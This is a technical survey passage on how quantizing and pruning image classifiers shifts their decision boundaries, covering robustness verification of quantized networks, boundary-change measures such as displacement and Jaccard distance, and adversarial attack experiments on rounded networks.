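In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) used a network with one input, four hidden units and two outputs to show that a quantized network with more bits does not always behave more like the original. The 6-bit version may not be robust even if the 8-bit and 4-bit versions both are.

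The bottom output copies the input x. The top output is a constant, computed by multiplying 1/2 by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, multiplying by 3/2 again, and finally multiplying by 8. In exact arithmetic this constant is 3, so the top class wins when x is below 3 and the bottom class when x is above 3. One fractional bit is enough to store every weight exactly, so rounding the weights doesn't change them. The versions differ only because the quantized network truncates the result of each step, dropping any digits that don't fit.

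| Fractional bits | After first × 3/2 | 1 minus that | After second × 3/2 | Top score, and so the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (same as exact) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

All three versions assign the input 1.5 to the top class. If the input can change by up to 1, it can reach 2.5, which crosses the boundary at 2 but not those at 3 and 4, so an attack exists only against the version with 2 fractional bits. If the input is 4.5 and can change by up to 2, it can fall to 2.5, so the 2-bit version is robust and the other two are not. Attacks don't always transfer between those two either, since lowering the input to 3.5 changes the 1-bit version's prediction but not the 3-bit version's.

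Rounding to the nearest value instead of truncating doesn't remove the problem. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three, so the rounded value falls and then rises.

### Handwritten digits at 6 to 10 bits

To see how often this happens in a trained classifier, Giacobbe and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 10 outputs, for 890 neurons in total. They trained it in floating point, then applied PTQ to the weights and activations without retraining. The inputs stayed at their original 8 bits.

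For each quantized version, they translated the exact integer arithmetic, including truncation, into a logical formula that is true only for a successful attack. A solver then either found an attack or proved that none exists. They checked 300 test images, allowing each pixel to change by one step on the 8-bit input scale for the first 200 and by two steps for the rest. For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a complete verifier for real-valued networks, on the original network. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, leaving 244 that every method resolved. If the hardest images to verify tend to lie near a boundary, excluding them may make all the networks look more robust than they are.

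In the table below, a real-valued verdict is wrong if it differs from the exact verdict for the quantized network.

| Bits | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference (points) | Real-valued verdict wrong | Images where gradient search missed an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 3.7 | 28.3% | 3 |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 5.3 | 8.2% | 4 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3.3 | 3.3% | 2 |
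| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 2.9 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 4.1 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Original | 94.7% | 91.4% | 3.3 | – | 0 |

At 6 bits, robust accuracy is 21.7 points lower than in the original network, and standard accuracy is 21.3 points lower. The gap between standard and robust accuracy stays at about 3 to 5 points at every bit-width, and each image counts for 0.4 points. Most of the loss in robust accuracy at low bit-widths therefore comes from the loss in standard accuracy. The experiment provides little evidence that rounding moved the boundary closer to the images the network still classified correctly, at least within these very small perturbation budgets.

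The original network's verdict was wrong for the 6-bit network on 61 images, where the original was provably robust and the quantized version was not. Judging by their figures, Giacobbe and colleagues seem to count an image as non-robust if the network misclassifies it before any attack. If so, the 6-bit network classified only 9images correctly but left them open to attack, so it misclassified at least 52 of the 61 without any attack. The verdict was also wrong in the other direction on 8 images, where the original was open to attack and the 6-bit version was robust.

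At 9 and 10 bits, only two verdicts were wrong, one in each direction. Even so, when the original and the 10-bit network were both vulnerable, a fifth of the attacks found on the original (about four of 20) failed on the 10-bit version. As in the tiny network, some images also switched back and forth between robust and vulnerable as the bit width changed, and some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

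The gradient search, an iterated form of FGSM, missed no attacks on the original or the 10-bit network, but on the 7-bit network it missed attacks on about a tenth of the non-robust images. Gradient masking could produce this pattern, although the numbers are too small to show a trend across bit-widths.

### Faster verification of quantized networks

The median time for these proofs rose from 18 minutes per image at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. They proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits, but every attempt at 7 bits or more ran out of time.

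Henzinger and colleagues sped up the solver by calculating each unit's range beforehand and removing cases that could never occur. On a 6-bit MNIST network of the same size, this cut the median time from at least 2,798 seconds to 5 seconds. At a budget of four pixel steps, their method settled 54 of 97 images, while the older method settled one. They trained this network with QAT, so its robustness cannot be compared directly with that of the earlier PTQ networks.

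Verifying a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete when linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs, as they do for L-infinity robustness. A proposed attack is therefore quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which suggests a harder problem, but later readers often misunderstood this result. The proof allows conditions on individual bits of the output and treats the bit-width as a separate input written in binary, so a short input can specify an enormous width.

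*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) separated these assumptions. With linear conditions, the problem is NP-complete for quantized networks too. It remains NP-complete with conditions on individual bits if the network has already been quantized. Rounding therefore doesn't put the ordinary robustness question in a harder complexity class, but it can still slow down a particular solver. Linear-programming methods, for example, become inefficient because rounding turns a ReLU's two linear pieces into a staircase with many flat steps.

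*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) encoded those steps as constraints on whole numbers and used an integer-programming solver. The tool was about a hundred times faster than that of Henzinger and colleagues, and handled budgets of up to 30 pixel steps on networks of 858 to 894 neurons. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that QAT networks with more bits were much more robust than those with fewer, though their accuracy was similar. In the PTQ result, by contrast, accuracy and robustness fell together. The difference in robustness between the QAT networks can't be attributed to rounding alone.

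Other tools compare the quantized network with its original. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) searches for the smallest number of bits per layer that provably preserves the label everywhere in a region around each chosen input. When the verifier finds an input on which the two networks disagree, the search adds it to a list of inputs that every later candidate network must label correctly. The method rounds weights and biases without retraining, and the larger of its two MNIST networks had only 35 hidden units.

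*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds how far rounding can change each score over a whole region of inputs. This is η in the rule for when compression is certain not to change a label. The paper represents the possible values of each layer as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat faces that encodes how the values depend on one another. It tests the method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units, not on image classifiers.

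Debbas and colleagues analyze the two networks separately and then subtract the results, so the bound includes much of the ordinary variation in the outputs. Such bounds are useful close to an image but become uninformative farther away. With inputs allowed to vary by 3/256, the tighter version of their method gave error ranges with an average width of 1.4, against 8.5 for an earlier method. At 26/256, the average width grew to 706, wider than the earlier method's 435. At 19/256, moving from 6 to 10 bits changed the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, so almost none of the width there can come from rounding.

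*SimCert* (2026) notes that existing tools for comparing two networks can handle most quantized networks, because quantization leaves the architecture unchanged, but do not support pruning. Researchers mostly judge the accuracy lost to pruning by testing. *MUC-G4* (2025) verifies compressed networks by reusing parts of the original network's proofs. These parts carried over well to quantized networks, which suggests that most ReLU units kept their on/off states. They carried over less well to pruned networks, where the verifier had to search more. This is modest evidence that quantization preserves more of a network's internal structure than pruning does, but it doesn't measure the distance to the decision boundary.

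### Easier to prove robust, or more robust?

Pruning can increase the number of images that a verifier proves robust without moving the decision boundary farther from any of them. In the worked example, deleting the third unit brought the boundary closer, from an L-infinity distance of 0.41 to 0.30. Interval arithmetic still proves robustness up to exactly 0.30 for both networks, because the deleted unit was the one that made the bound loose.

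Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, tested both weight pruning and the removal of whole channels, which is filter pruning. They used a seven-layer convolutional network and repeatedly pruned it, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and retrained. They then ran a complete verifier on 200 images with a limit of 300 seconds each, and reported the pruning level with the most proofs. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 2/255:

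| Training | Network | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 |
| Adversarial | 35% of channels left | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 |
| Adversarial | 3% of weights left | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 |
| Certified | Unpruned | 54.1% | – | 43.0% | 7 |
| Certified | 79% of channels left | 59.2% | – | 47.5% | 6 |
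| Certified | 13% of weights left | 61.0% | – | 50.1% | 7 |

With adversarial training, removing channels raised the share of images proved robust from 1.5% to 26.0%, but adversarial accuracy fell by 19 points. True robust accuracy lies between these two measures, so it is between 1.5% and 68.6% for the unpruned network and between 26.0% and 49.6% for the pruned one. On the unpruned network, the verifier spent an average of nearly its full 300 seconds per image, which means it left most images undecided. The pruned network is clearly easier to verify, but the attacks suggest that it is less robust.

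Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the extra proofs partly to a smaller share of unstable units. With fewer of these units, the verifier has fewer cases to split, but the network also has fewer places to bend its boundary between classes, which may explain the lost accuracy.

Certified training adds calculated bounds to the training loss, which makes the network easier to verify. With this training, the gain in robustness from pruning appears to be real. The verifier averaged only 7 seconds per image on the unpruned network, so at most about 2% of images can have reached the 300-second limit. The unpruned network's true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 45%, below the 47.5% proved after channel removal.

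Channel removal raised standard accuracy by 5.1 points and the share of images proved robust by only 4.5 points, so an image that the retrained network classified correctly was not much more likely to be provably robust. At the larger budget of 8/255, channel removal raised the proved share only from 29.3% to 29.8%. Choosing the best pruning level on the same 200 images also favours the pruned networks.

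*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) makes a stronger claim for networks that control simulated robots. Its main theorem is that pruning alone never worsens a certified bound, which agrees with the argument that deletion can't raise a product of spectral norms. The paper also notes that a lower global bound does not remove weaknesses to specific inputs. The title is therefore broader than the theorem, which concerns the bound and not the true distance to the decision boundary.

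### Pruning and rounding certified networks without retraining

In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) introduced CACTUS, a method that prepares networks for compression during training. For pruning, CACTUS trains the full network together with a copy that has between a quarter and three-quarters of its weights removed. For quantization, it trains against small worst-case changes to the weights, which stand in for rounding errors. The networks need no retraining after compression. Their baseline was SABR, a certified training method that does not account for compression.

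The table below gives their results for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 2/255. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then the share proved robust.

| Compression | Baseline | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2%, 62.8% | 78.3%, 61.9% |
| 50% structured pruning | 76.3%, 56.9% | 78.0%, 62.6% |
| 70% structured pruning | 71.6%, 54.9% | 76.4%, 61.6% |
| 70% weight pruning | 73.3%, 57.3% | 79.3%, 64.7% |
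| 8-bit integers | 68.3%, 17.9% | 71.2%, 58.3% |

The only pruning used in CACTUS training was weight pruning, not structured pruning, which removes whole units or channels. The 8-bit CACTUS figures come from a separate network trained for quantization. Before compression, that network had 75.8% standard accuracy and was proved robust on 60.7% of images.

In the baseline, 70% structured pruning lowered standard accuracy by 7.6 points and proved robustness by 7.9 points, so the two again fell by similar amounts. At the larger perturbation budget of 8/255, the same pruning lowered standard accuracy by 6.2 points but proved robustness by 12.8 points. Deleting filters can shrink the gap between class scores, and proving robustness at a larger budget requires a larger gap. CACTUS reduced the loss in proved robustness at 8/255 to 4.4 points.

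The baseline's collapse after 8-bit rounding is doubtful evidence that quantization does more damage than pruning. The same baseline lost 12 points of standard accuracy when switched to 16-bit floating point, a much finer format that normally has little effect on accuracy, which suggests a problem with the set-up. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a ResNet-18 trained with the baseline method lost only 3.1 points of standard accuracy and 2.2 points of proved robustness after 8-bit rounding, compared with 7.0 and 5.9 points after 70% pruning.

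Xu and Singh also do not say whether their verifier models integer rounding inside the network. If the verifier treats activations as real numbers, its proofs do not strictly apply to the 8-bit network that a device would run. The wrong verdicts on MNIST show that this difference can change the verdict, although at 8 bits it did so for only 3.3% of images.

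## Measurements of the boundary before and after quantization

Kiselev's *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, which supplied the displacement formula, measures how far rounding moves the boundary and how much it turns it in small image classifiers. Most of its experiments use PTQ, so the differences in those experiments come from rounding, not extra training. A verifier can prove that the boundary stays outside a given distance from an image, but it does not measure either change.

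### Five ways to compare two boundaries

Kiselev compares the quantized network with the original in five main ways:

- Displacement is the estimated distance that the boundary moves near an image: the change in the gap between the top two scores, divided by the gap's sensitivity.
- The turning angle is the angle between the old and new boundary normals, the directions perpendicular to the boundary. The gradient of the score gap gives each normal. Kiselev reports the cosine of the angle, which is 1 if the boundary has not turned.
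- Jaccard distance compares where the two boundaries run on a flat two-dimensional slice through the space of images. Kiselev lays a grid over the slice and marks the cells that contain each network's boundary. The distance is 1 minus the number of cells marked for both networks, divided by the number marked for at least one.
- The flip rate is the share of test images whose label changes.
- The band flip rate is the same share among the 20% of test images for which the original network's top two scores are closest.

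The band is only a stand-in for the images nearest the boundary, and displacement and turning angle are only local estimates.

### Handwritten digits from 8 bits to 2

The most detailed results are for a small set of handwritten digits from the scikit-learn software library, stored as 8 × 8 pixel images. Kiselev rounded the weights of a shallow, fully connected network without retraining it. The slice follows the two directions in which the images vary most. The published percentages match a single network tested on 450 images, so each image accounts for about 0.2 percentage points.

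| Weights | Accuracy | Flip rate | Distance (10th percentile) | Median displacement | Median turn | Jaccard distance | Slice labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | – | 0.181 | – | – | – | – |
| 8 bits | 97.6% | 0% | 0.180 | 0.002 | under 1° | 0.428 | 0.6% |
| 4 bits | 97.3% | 0.2% | 0.185 | 0.029 | 6° | 0.970 | 9.5% |
| 3 bits | 96.4% | 2.2% | 0.131 | 0.089 | 13° | 0.985 | 32.2% |
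| 2 bits | 87.8% | 11.3% | 0.045 | 0.195 | 33° | 0.986 | 59.3% |

The fourth column gives the 10th percentile of the test images' distances to the boundary. This distance hardly changes at 8 bits. At 4 bits the boundary has typically moved by about a sixth of this distance, but the distance itself still hardly changes, probably because the boundary moved toward some images and away from others. The distance is 28% shorter than in the original network at 3 bits and 75% shorter at 2 bits.

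Few labels change until the displacements are as large as the distances to the boundary. At 4 bits, the 90th-percentile displacement is 0.062, about a third of the original 10th-percentile distance, and one image changes label. At 3 bits, the 90th-percentile displacement is 0.199, which exceeds that distance, and ten images change label. At 2 bits, 51 images change label.

Turning the boundary changes its distance from an image much less than these displacements do. If a flat boundary pivots about the point nearest to an image, its distance from the image is multiplied by the cosine of the angle. A turn of 13 degrees therefore brings it 2.5% closer, and a turn of 33 degrees brings it 16% closer. Most of the distance lost at 3 and 2 bits must come from changes in the score gap and its sensitivity.

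Using the logit margin instead of the distance to the boundary would have given a different impression. At 4 bits the tenth-percentile margin rose by 6%, from 2.84 to 3.02, while the tenth-percentile distance rose by only 2.5%. At 2 bits the tenth-percentile margin was negative, because more than a tenth of the images were misclassified, but the distance was still positive. The distance is evidently unsigned, so at 2 bits it includes images that have already crossed the boundary.

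### How a straight boundary can score the maximum Jaccard distance

At 8 bits the Jaccard distance was 0.428, even though no test image changed label and the typical displacement was 0.002.

Suppose a slice has 100 × 100 cells, with the left 50 columns labelled "cat" and the right 50 labelled "dog". A cell is a boundary cell if its right-hand neighbour has a different label, so the boundary cells are the 100 cells of column 50. If the boundary moves one column to the right, they are the cells of column 51. The old and new boundaries have no cells in common, so the Jaccard distance between them is 1, the maximum, although only 100 of the 10,000 cells (1%) have changed label.

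Moving the boundary by 30 columns also gives a Jaccard distance of 1, although 30% of the cells change label. The measure saturates once the new boundary shares no cells with the old one. The digits results show the same effect. Between 4 and 2 bits, the share of slice points that changed label rose from 9.5% to 59.3%, while the Jaccard distance rose only from 0.970 to 0.986.

The Jaccard distance also does not measure roughness. Suppose the boundary moves one column to the right in every second row and stays where it was in the others. It is now jagged, but half of its old cells are still marked, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 50/150, or 0.67. This is lower than the distance for the straight boundary that moved by one column.

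Jaccard distances also depend on cell size, so distances from different grids or slices are not comparable. Kiselev's grids are coarse, so a small shift in the boundary can leave every marked cell unchanged or replace whole stretches of them, depending on where the boundary started.

Some measures used in image segmentation to compare the outlines of objects tolerate small shifts. *Boundary IoU* (2021) compares only the parts of two regions that lie within a set distance of their outlines. On the grid above, with a strip five columns wide on the "cat" side, a one-column shift leaves four of six columns in common, for a distance of 0.33. A 30-column shift still gives a distance of 1. *BoundMatch* (2025) also uses a score that counts boundary pixels as matching if they lie within five pixels of each other, and describes it as robust to slight shifts but sensitive to fragmented boundaries. Such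 a score would distinguish a moved boundary from a broken one better than the Jaccard distance does.

Another weakness of a slice is that few of its points resemble real images. At 4 bits, 9.5% of the points on the digits slice changed label, compared with 0.2% of the test images. Training only weakly constrains the scores far from the data, and the boundary moves farthest where the score gap is flat. Much of the change on the slice may therefore be in regions where no image of a digit would fall.

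### Points where three classes meet

To see how the boundary on the digits slice rearranges, Kiselev blended the weights of neighbouring versions of the network, such as the 8-bit and 4-bit versions, in gradually changing proportions and looked for two kinds of event. In the first, two strands of the boundary between the same two classes touch and reconnect, as when two separate "cat" patches merge. Where the strands touch, the gap between the two classes' scores is zero and has no slope in either direction of the slice. In the second, the boundary reconnects at a junction where three classes meet.

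Kiselev selected one large change in each of the three transitions, between 8 and 4 bits, 4 and 3 bits, and 3 and 2 bits. The Jaccard distance jumped by 0.12, 0.41 and 0.49 during these changes. None of them involved a two-class reconnection, but the detector found 12, 34 and 17 cells with three-class junctions.

This is reasonable evidence that junctions are where low-bit rounding visibly rearranges the boundary, but it comes from only three events on one slice. The search is also more likely to find junctions, because a three-class junction normally persists as the weights change, while a two-class reconnection happens at a single instant of the blending and a coarse grid can easily miss it. One junction may also occupy several neighbouring cells, so the 34 cells may represent fewer than 34 junctions.

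### Which images change label

Quantizing Kiselev's CIFAR-10 network to 6 bits lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed 5.3% of its predicted labels. In the fifth of images whose top two scores were closest, 24.5% of labels changed, which accounts for 4.9 of the 5.3 points. Only about 0.5% of the other images changed label. These figures are averages over three training runs on the full dataset.

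Label changes are less concentrated in the band at lower bit-widths. In a smaller trial with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the band contained nearly all the label changes at 6 bits, about two-thirds at 4 bits and about two-fifths at 3 bits. At 3 bits, rounding changed 26% of all labels, so many of the changes had to occur in images whose top class scored clearly above the others.

Both classifiers are weak by current standards, with accuracies of 70% on the full dataset and about 56% in the smaller trial, so each made many close decisions that quantization could flip. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, ran a similar check on public ImageNet classifiers. Rane converted them without retraining, using the documented 8-bit settings of four tools that developers use to prepare networks for phones and servers, and compared the labels of 7,854 photographs before and after conversion.

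One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 lost 0.15 points of accuracy but changed 4.1% of the predicted labels, or about 320. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, and the remaining 100 or so changes were from one wrong label to another. In a typical case from another tool, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the converted network ranked "cocker spaniel" first.

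For ResNet-50, the gap between the top two probabilities was a good predictor of which labels would change. When an image whose label changed was paired at random with one whose label did not, the first had the smaller gap in 90 to 97% of cases, depending on the tool. Rane had predicted at least 85% for every network and tool, but the figure was as low as 63% for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet. In those two networks, 8-bit conversion reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 84 percentage points and changed many confident labels too. This agrees with Kiselev's figures at 3 and 4 bits, where a small gap identifies the images at risk from mild rounding but not from rounding that severely damages the network.

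Rane also found that much of the change depended on an arbitrary choice of sample images. To quantize activations, a tool first runs these images through the network to find the range of activation values. Two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50, made with the same tool but different samples of 256 images, disagreed with each other on 3.4% of the labels, almost as often as the 8-bit network disagreed with the original. A boundary measurement on one quantized copy therefore may not apply to another copy with the same bit-width, whose boundary may have moved in a different direction.

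Kiselev found only a modest difference between the two forms of PTQ. In the smaller CIFAR-10 trial at 6 bits, rounding the weights alone changed 3.7% of the labels, and rounding both weights and activations changed 4.6%. The Jaccard distances were 0.18 and 0.21, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both measures, although the changes were also larger in the full CIFAR-10 experiment when Kiselev rounded both.

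#### Networks that train with rounding

Kiselev's QAT networks changed more. In the smaller trial, the QAT network with 4-bit weights and activations met the accuracy target, but retraining had not restored the original boundary. 16.7% of its labels differed from the original network's, and the Jaccard distance was 0.48, even though Kiselev had trained it to imitate the original's scores.

In an earlier study, *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained image and text classifiers in four ways and then quantized each one. The QAT networks had the fewest label changes, which appears to contradict Kiselev's result. But Hu and colleagues compared each QAT network with itself before the final rounding, while Kiselev compared the QAT network with a separate original. QAT can prepare a network so well for rounding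 that the last step changes little, even if the training before it has moved the boundary a long way.

Hu and colleagues also tried retraining the original networks on the inputs whose labels had changed. This did not reduce the number of changes after quantization, because new inputs changed label instead. They found, as the later studies did, that the gap between the top two probabilities best predicted a label change.

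### Does rounding make the boundary rougher?

Displacement and turning do not show whether the boundary's shape has changed. A flat boundary can shift and turn while staying flat, and both measurements can miss a change in shape, such as the sharper fold that rounding produced in the three-unit example.

Boo, Shin and Sung (2020), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, came closest to observing the roughness of the boundary directly. They trained fully connected networks on points in a plane, with two classes arranged in interleaved semicircles. Because the networks had only two inputs, one picture can show the whole decision map. They retrained every network after quantizing it, so the pictures show the combined effect of rounding and retraining.

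With 2-bit weights, the pattern of semicircles became distorted, and the map resembled that of a network too small to learn the task. With 2-bit activations, the map looked noisy, with speckles of the wrong class. Boo and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of error. A rounded weight has the same error for every input, so it distorts the whole map. The error in a rounded activation depends on where the value falls between two quantization levels, so it varies from point to point. Wider layers reduced both effects. Extra layers reduced the distortion from rounded weights but not the noise from rounded activations, and sometimes made the noise worse.

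These pictures suggest that rounding activations roughens a boundary in a way that rounding weights does not. However, the evidence is only visual and comes from networks with two inputs at a very low bit-width. Kiselev's later measurements on CIFAR-10 do not establish whether the speckles also appear in image classifiers at 6 or 8 bits, because the Jaccard distance does not distinguish speckles from a shift of the boundary.

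Coarse weights don't force a decision boundary to be simple. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) proves that when a ReLU network's weights can take only three values, the largest possible number of linear pieces still grows exponentially with depth, as it does for ordinary networks. A network rounded after training may have far fewer pieces than this maximum, and its decision boundary passes through only some of them.

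Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, studied a related property, how images cluster inside a network. They recorded a layer's activations for 200 CIFAR-10 images and treated each image's activations as a point. Their method links points closer than some threshold, then raises the threshold and records which clusters merge. This is the simplest form of persistent homology, a technique for describing the shape of data at many scales. A homogeneity score is high if each class stays together in a few clusters.

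Rounding the weights of a vision transformer to 8 bits without retraining lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 94.0%. The homogeneity of its activation clusters fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 in layer 11. In a ResNet-50, accuracy stayed at 89.5%, but the clusters changed. Because the method clusters activations of real images, it describes how well a layer separates the classes. It does not locate the boundary in input space, and clusters can fragment without making that boundary rougher.

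#### What would measure roughness

One option is to measure curvature at the boundary itself, as Paiton and colleagues do with the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the boundary's normal turns along the boundary. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, which are positive in directions where the boundary bows toward the image and negative where it bows away. They found both signs at every boundary point they examined.

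They also found much more curvature in slices that followed adversarial directions than in random ones. Kiselev used random slices and slices along the main variations in the data, where the boundary could look fairly flat even if it bends sharply in adversarial directions. A ReLU network's boundary is flat between folds, so any useful measure of its curvature has to average over some distance.

For weight-only PTQ, one can calculate the folds exactly. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) finds every linear piece of a ReLU network on a chosen two-dimensional slice, layer by layer, and then every segment of the boundary. Counting the segments and adding up the angles between them would show whether rounding had made the boundary more crooked. Because the method does not use a grid, we would not confuse a fold with a shift. It is practical for fairly large networks and takes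 about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions in a VGG-16 with 138 million weights. It requires a continuous function, so it does not work with rounded activations.

Another option is to measure the boundary's total surface area. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimate it by sampling random points in a region and counting how many lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. These points lie in a thin tube around the boundary, whose volume is roughly 2ε times the boundary's area. The area increases when the boundary develops folds, but stays nearly the same when a flat boundary shifts slightly.

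The width of the tube sets the scale of the measurement. A staircase along a 45-degree line is about 1.41 times as long as the line, however small its steps. The estimate includes this extra length when the tube is much thinner than a step but misses it when the tube is much wider. Repeating the estimate at several widths would show at what scale activation rounding roughens the boundary.

Burfitt and colleagues tested the measure on networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries. They used FGSM to test whether points were near the boundary, and noted that it worked poorly where gradients vanished. Measuring a network with rounded activations would require a different search, or the estimate would miss much of the boundary and make it look too smooth.

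### Choosing the bit-width by boundary change

Kiselev also tested whether boundary measurements can guide quantization. An accuracy-based rule picks the lowest bit-width that keeps accuracy and the flip rate within set limits on a calibration set. The boundary-aware rule adds limits on displacement, turning and Jaccard distance. The table lists each rule's bit-widths for weight-only PTQ and the results on separate test images.

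| Dataset | Accuracy rule: bits, flip rate, Jaccard | Boundary rule: bits, flip rate, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4, 0.9%, 0.83 | 8, 0.2%, 0.52 |
| MNIST | 3, 3.5%, 0.43 | 4, 1.2%, 0.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3, 6.8%, 0.61 | 5, 1.7%, 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 subset | 6, 3.7%, 0.18 | 8, 0.8%, 0.05 |

The boundary rule always led to fewer label changes but also to more bits, which doubled the weight storage on the digits. A stricter limit on the flip rate alone would also have led to more bits and fewer changes, so these results don't show that the extra measurements were necessary. For networks with rounded activations in the CIFAR-10 trial, including the QAT networks, every bit-width exceeded the boundary limits, so the rule would have ruled out quantization altogether.

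On the first three datasets, displacement divided by the original distance correlated with the later flip rate at 0.94 to 0.98. However, the networks on the digits ranged from 8 bits down to 2, and almost any measure of damage gets worse over such a range. A harder test would be to predict which of several networks with the same bit-width will change the most labels.

Another of Kiselev's trials held the bit-width fixed. Kiselev used an optimizer to choose whether to round each weight up or down, instead of always rounding to the nearest level, so that the network's scores stayed close to the original ones. Kiselev then added a term to preserve the gaps between scores near the boundary. At 4 bits, the extra term reduced the Jaccard distance from 0.457 to 0.435 and the share of close-call images whose top two classes swapped places from 36.0% to 35.6%. However, accuracy was lower than with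 ordinary rounding, and more labels changed overall than without the extra term.

At 6 bits, the term left the flip rates unchanged and slightly increased the Jaccard distance. At 3 bits, it raised accuracy from 50.7% to 51.2% but also raised the Jaccard distance from 0.564 to 0.648. The gain at 4 bits is small, and the measure can penalize a harmless shift, so it is hard to say whether the term improved the boundary for the images.

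### Preparing a network before rounding it

Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, changed the original network instead of the rounding method. To first order and without clipping, rounding can increase the loss by at most half a quantization step times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. They added this sum to the training loss as a penalty, for both weights and activations, during the last 15 epochs or in a separate round of fine-tuning. They then applied PTQ with no further training.

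| Network and data | Bits for weights and activations | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 11.5% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Full precision | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 6 | 63.8% | 66.4% |
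| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A stronger penalty raised the 4-bit accuracy on ImageNet to 55.3%, but lowered the full-precision accuracy to 64.0%.

Alizadeh and colleagues also drew slices of the input space through CIFAR-10 test images. In these slices, the penalty enlarged the decision regions around the images, both before and after quantization. This may be because the loss gradient with respect to the pixels is the gradient at the first layer multiplied by that layer's weights, so a penalty on gradients inside the network can also make the loss less sensitive to the image.

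But the pictures are weak evidence of greater robustness, because they show only a couple of images on random planes, which seldom contain the direction to the nearest boundary. A smaller loss gradient doesn't guarantee a greater distance to the boundary either, since the loss also flattens when a network's scores are scaled up, which doesn't move the boundary. The accuracy gains are much better supported. The penalty made these networks more tolerant of rounding, whether or not it moved the nearest boundary away from the images.

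## Attack experiments on quantized image classifiers

Rounding moves a network's decision boundaries toward some images and away from others. Attack experiments test whether, overall, small perturbations fool the rounded network more easily than the original. In an early study, *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found that rounding activations made classifiers easier to fool. But in another, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) found that coarser weights made them harder to fool, except under the weakest attacks. Both groups used QAT, which rounds during training, so their results do not carry over directly to PTQ.

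### How rounding can shrink or magnify a disturbance

If a layer rounds its activations to whole numbers, an attack that raises one activation from 0.3 to 0.4 has no effect on the next layer, because both values round to 0. Raising another activation from 0.45 to 0.55 has ten times the effect it would have without rounding, because the rounded value jumps from 0 to 1.

Lin and colleagues measured which effect dominates in a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with extra channels in each layer. They attacked 128 CIFAR-10 test images with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and recorded the activations after the first convolutional layer. They calculated the L2 distance between the clean and attacked activations, relative to the length of the clean ones, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced this relative distance at small budgets but increased it above 3/255.

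The crossover depends on where the activations lie between rounding thresholds. If they were spread evenly, a disturbance of size d, smaller than the step s, would push a fraction d/s of them over a threshold, and each of those would change by s. The mean squared disturbance would be (d/s) × s² = ds, which is larger than the original d². Rounding can therefore shrink a small disturbance only if most activations are well away from a threshold. This is plausible here because a ReLU outputs many zeros and small values. Lin and colleagues used a ReLU capped at 6, so 3-bit rounding has a step of about 0.86 and turns everything below 0.43 into zero. A stronger attack pushes more of these small values over the threshold.

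In a VGG-16 with rounded activations, the relative distance also grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits. Lin and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. A small perturbation in the image can become large by the time it reaches the deeper layers, where rounding magnifies it further.

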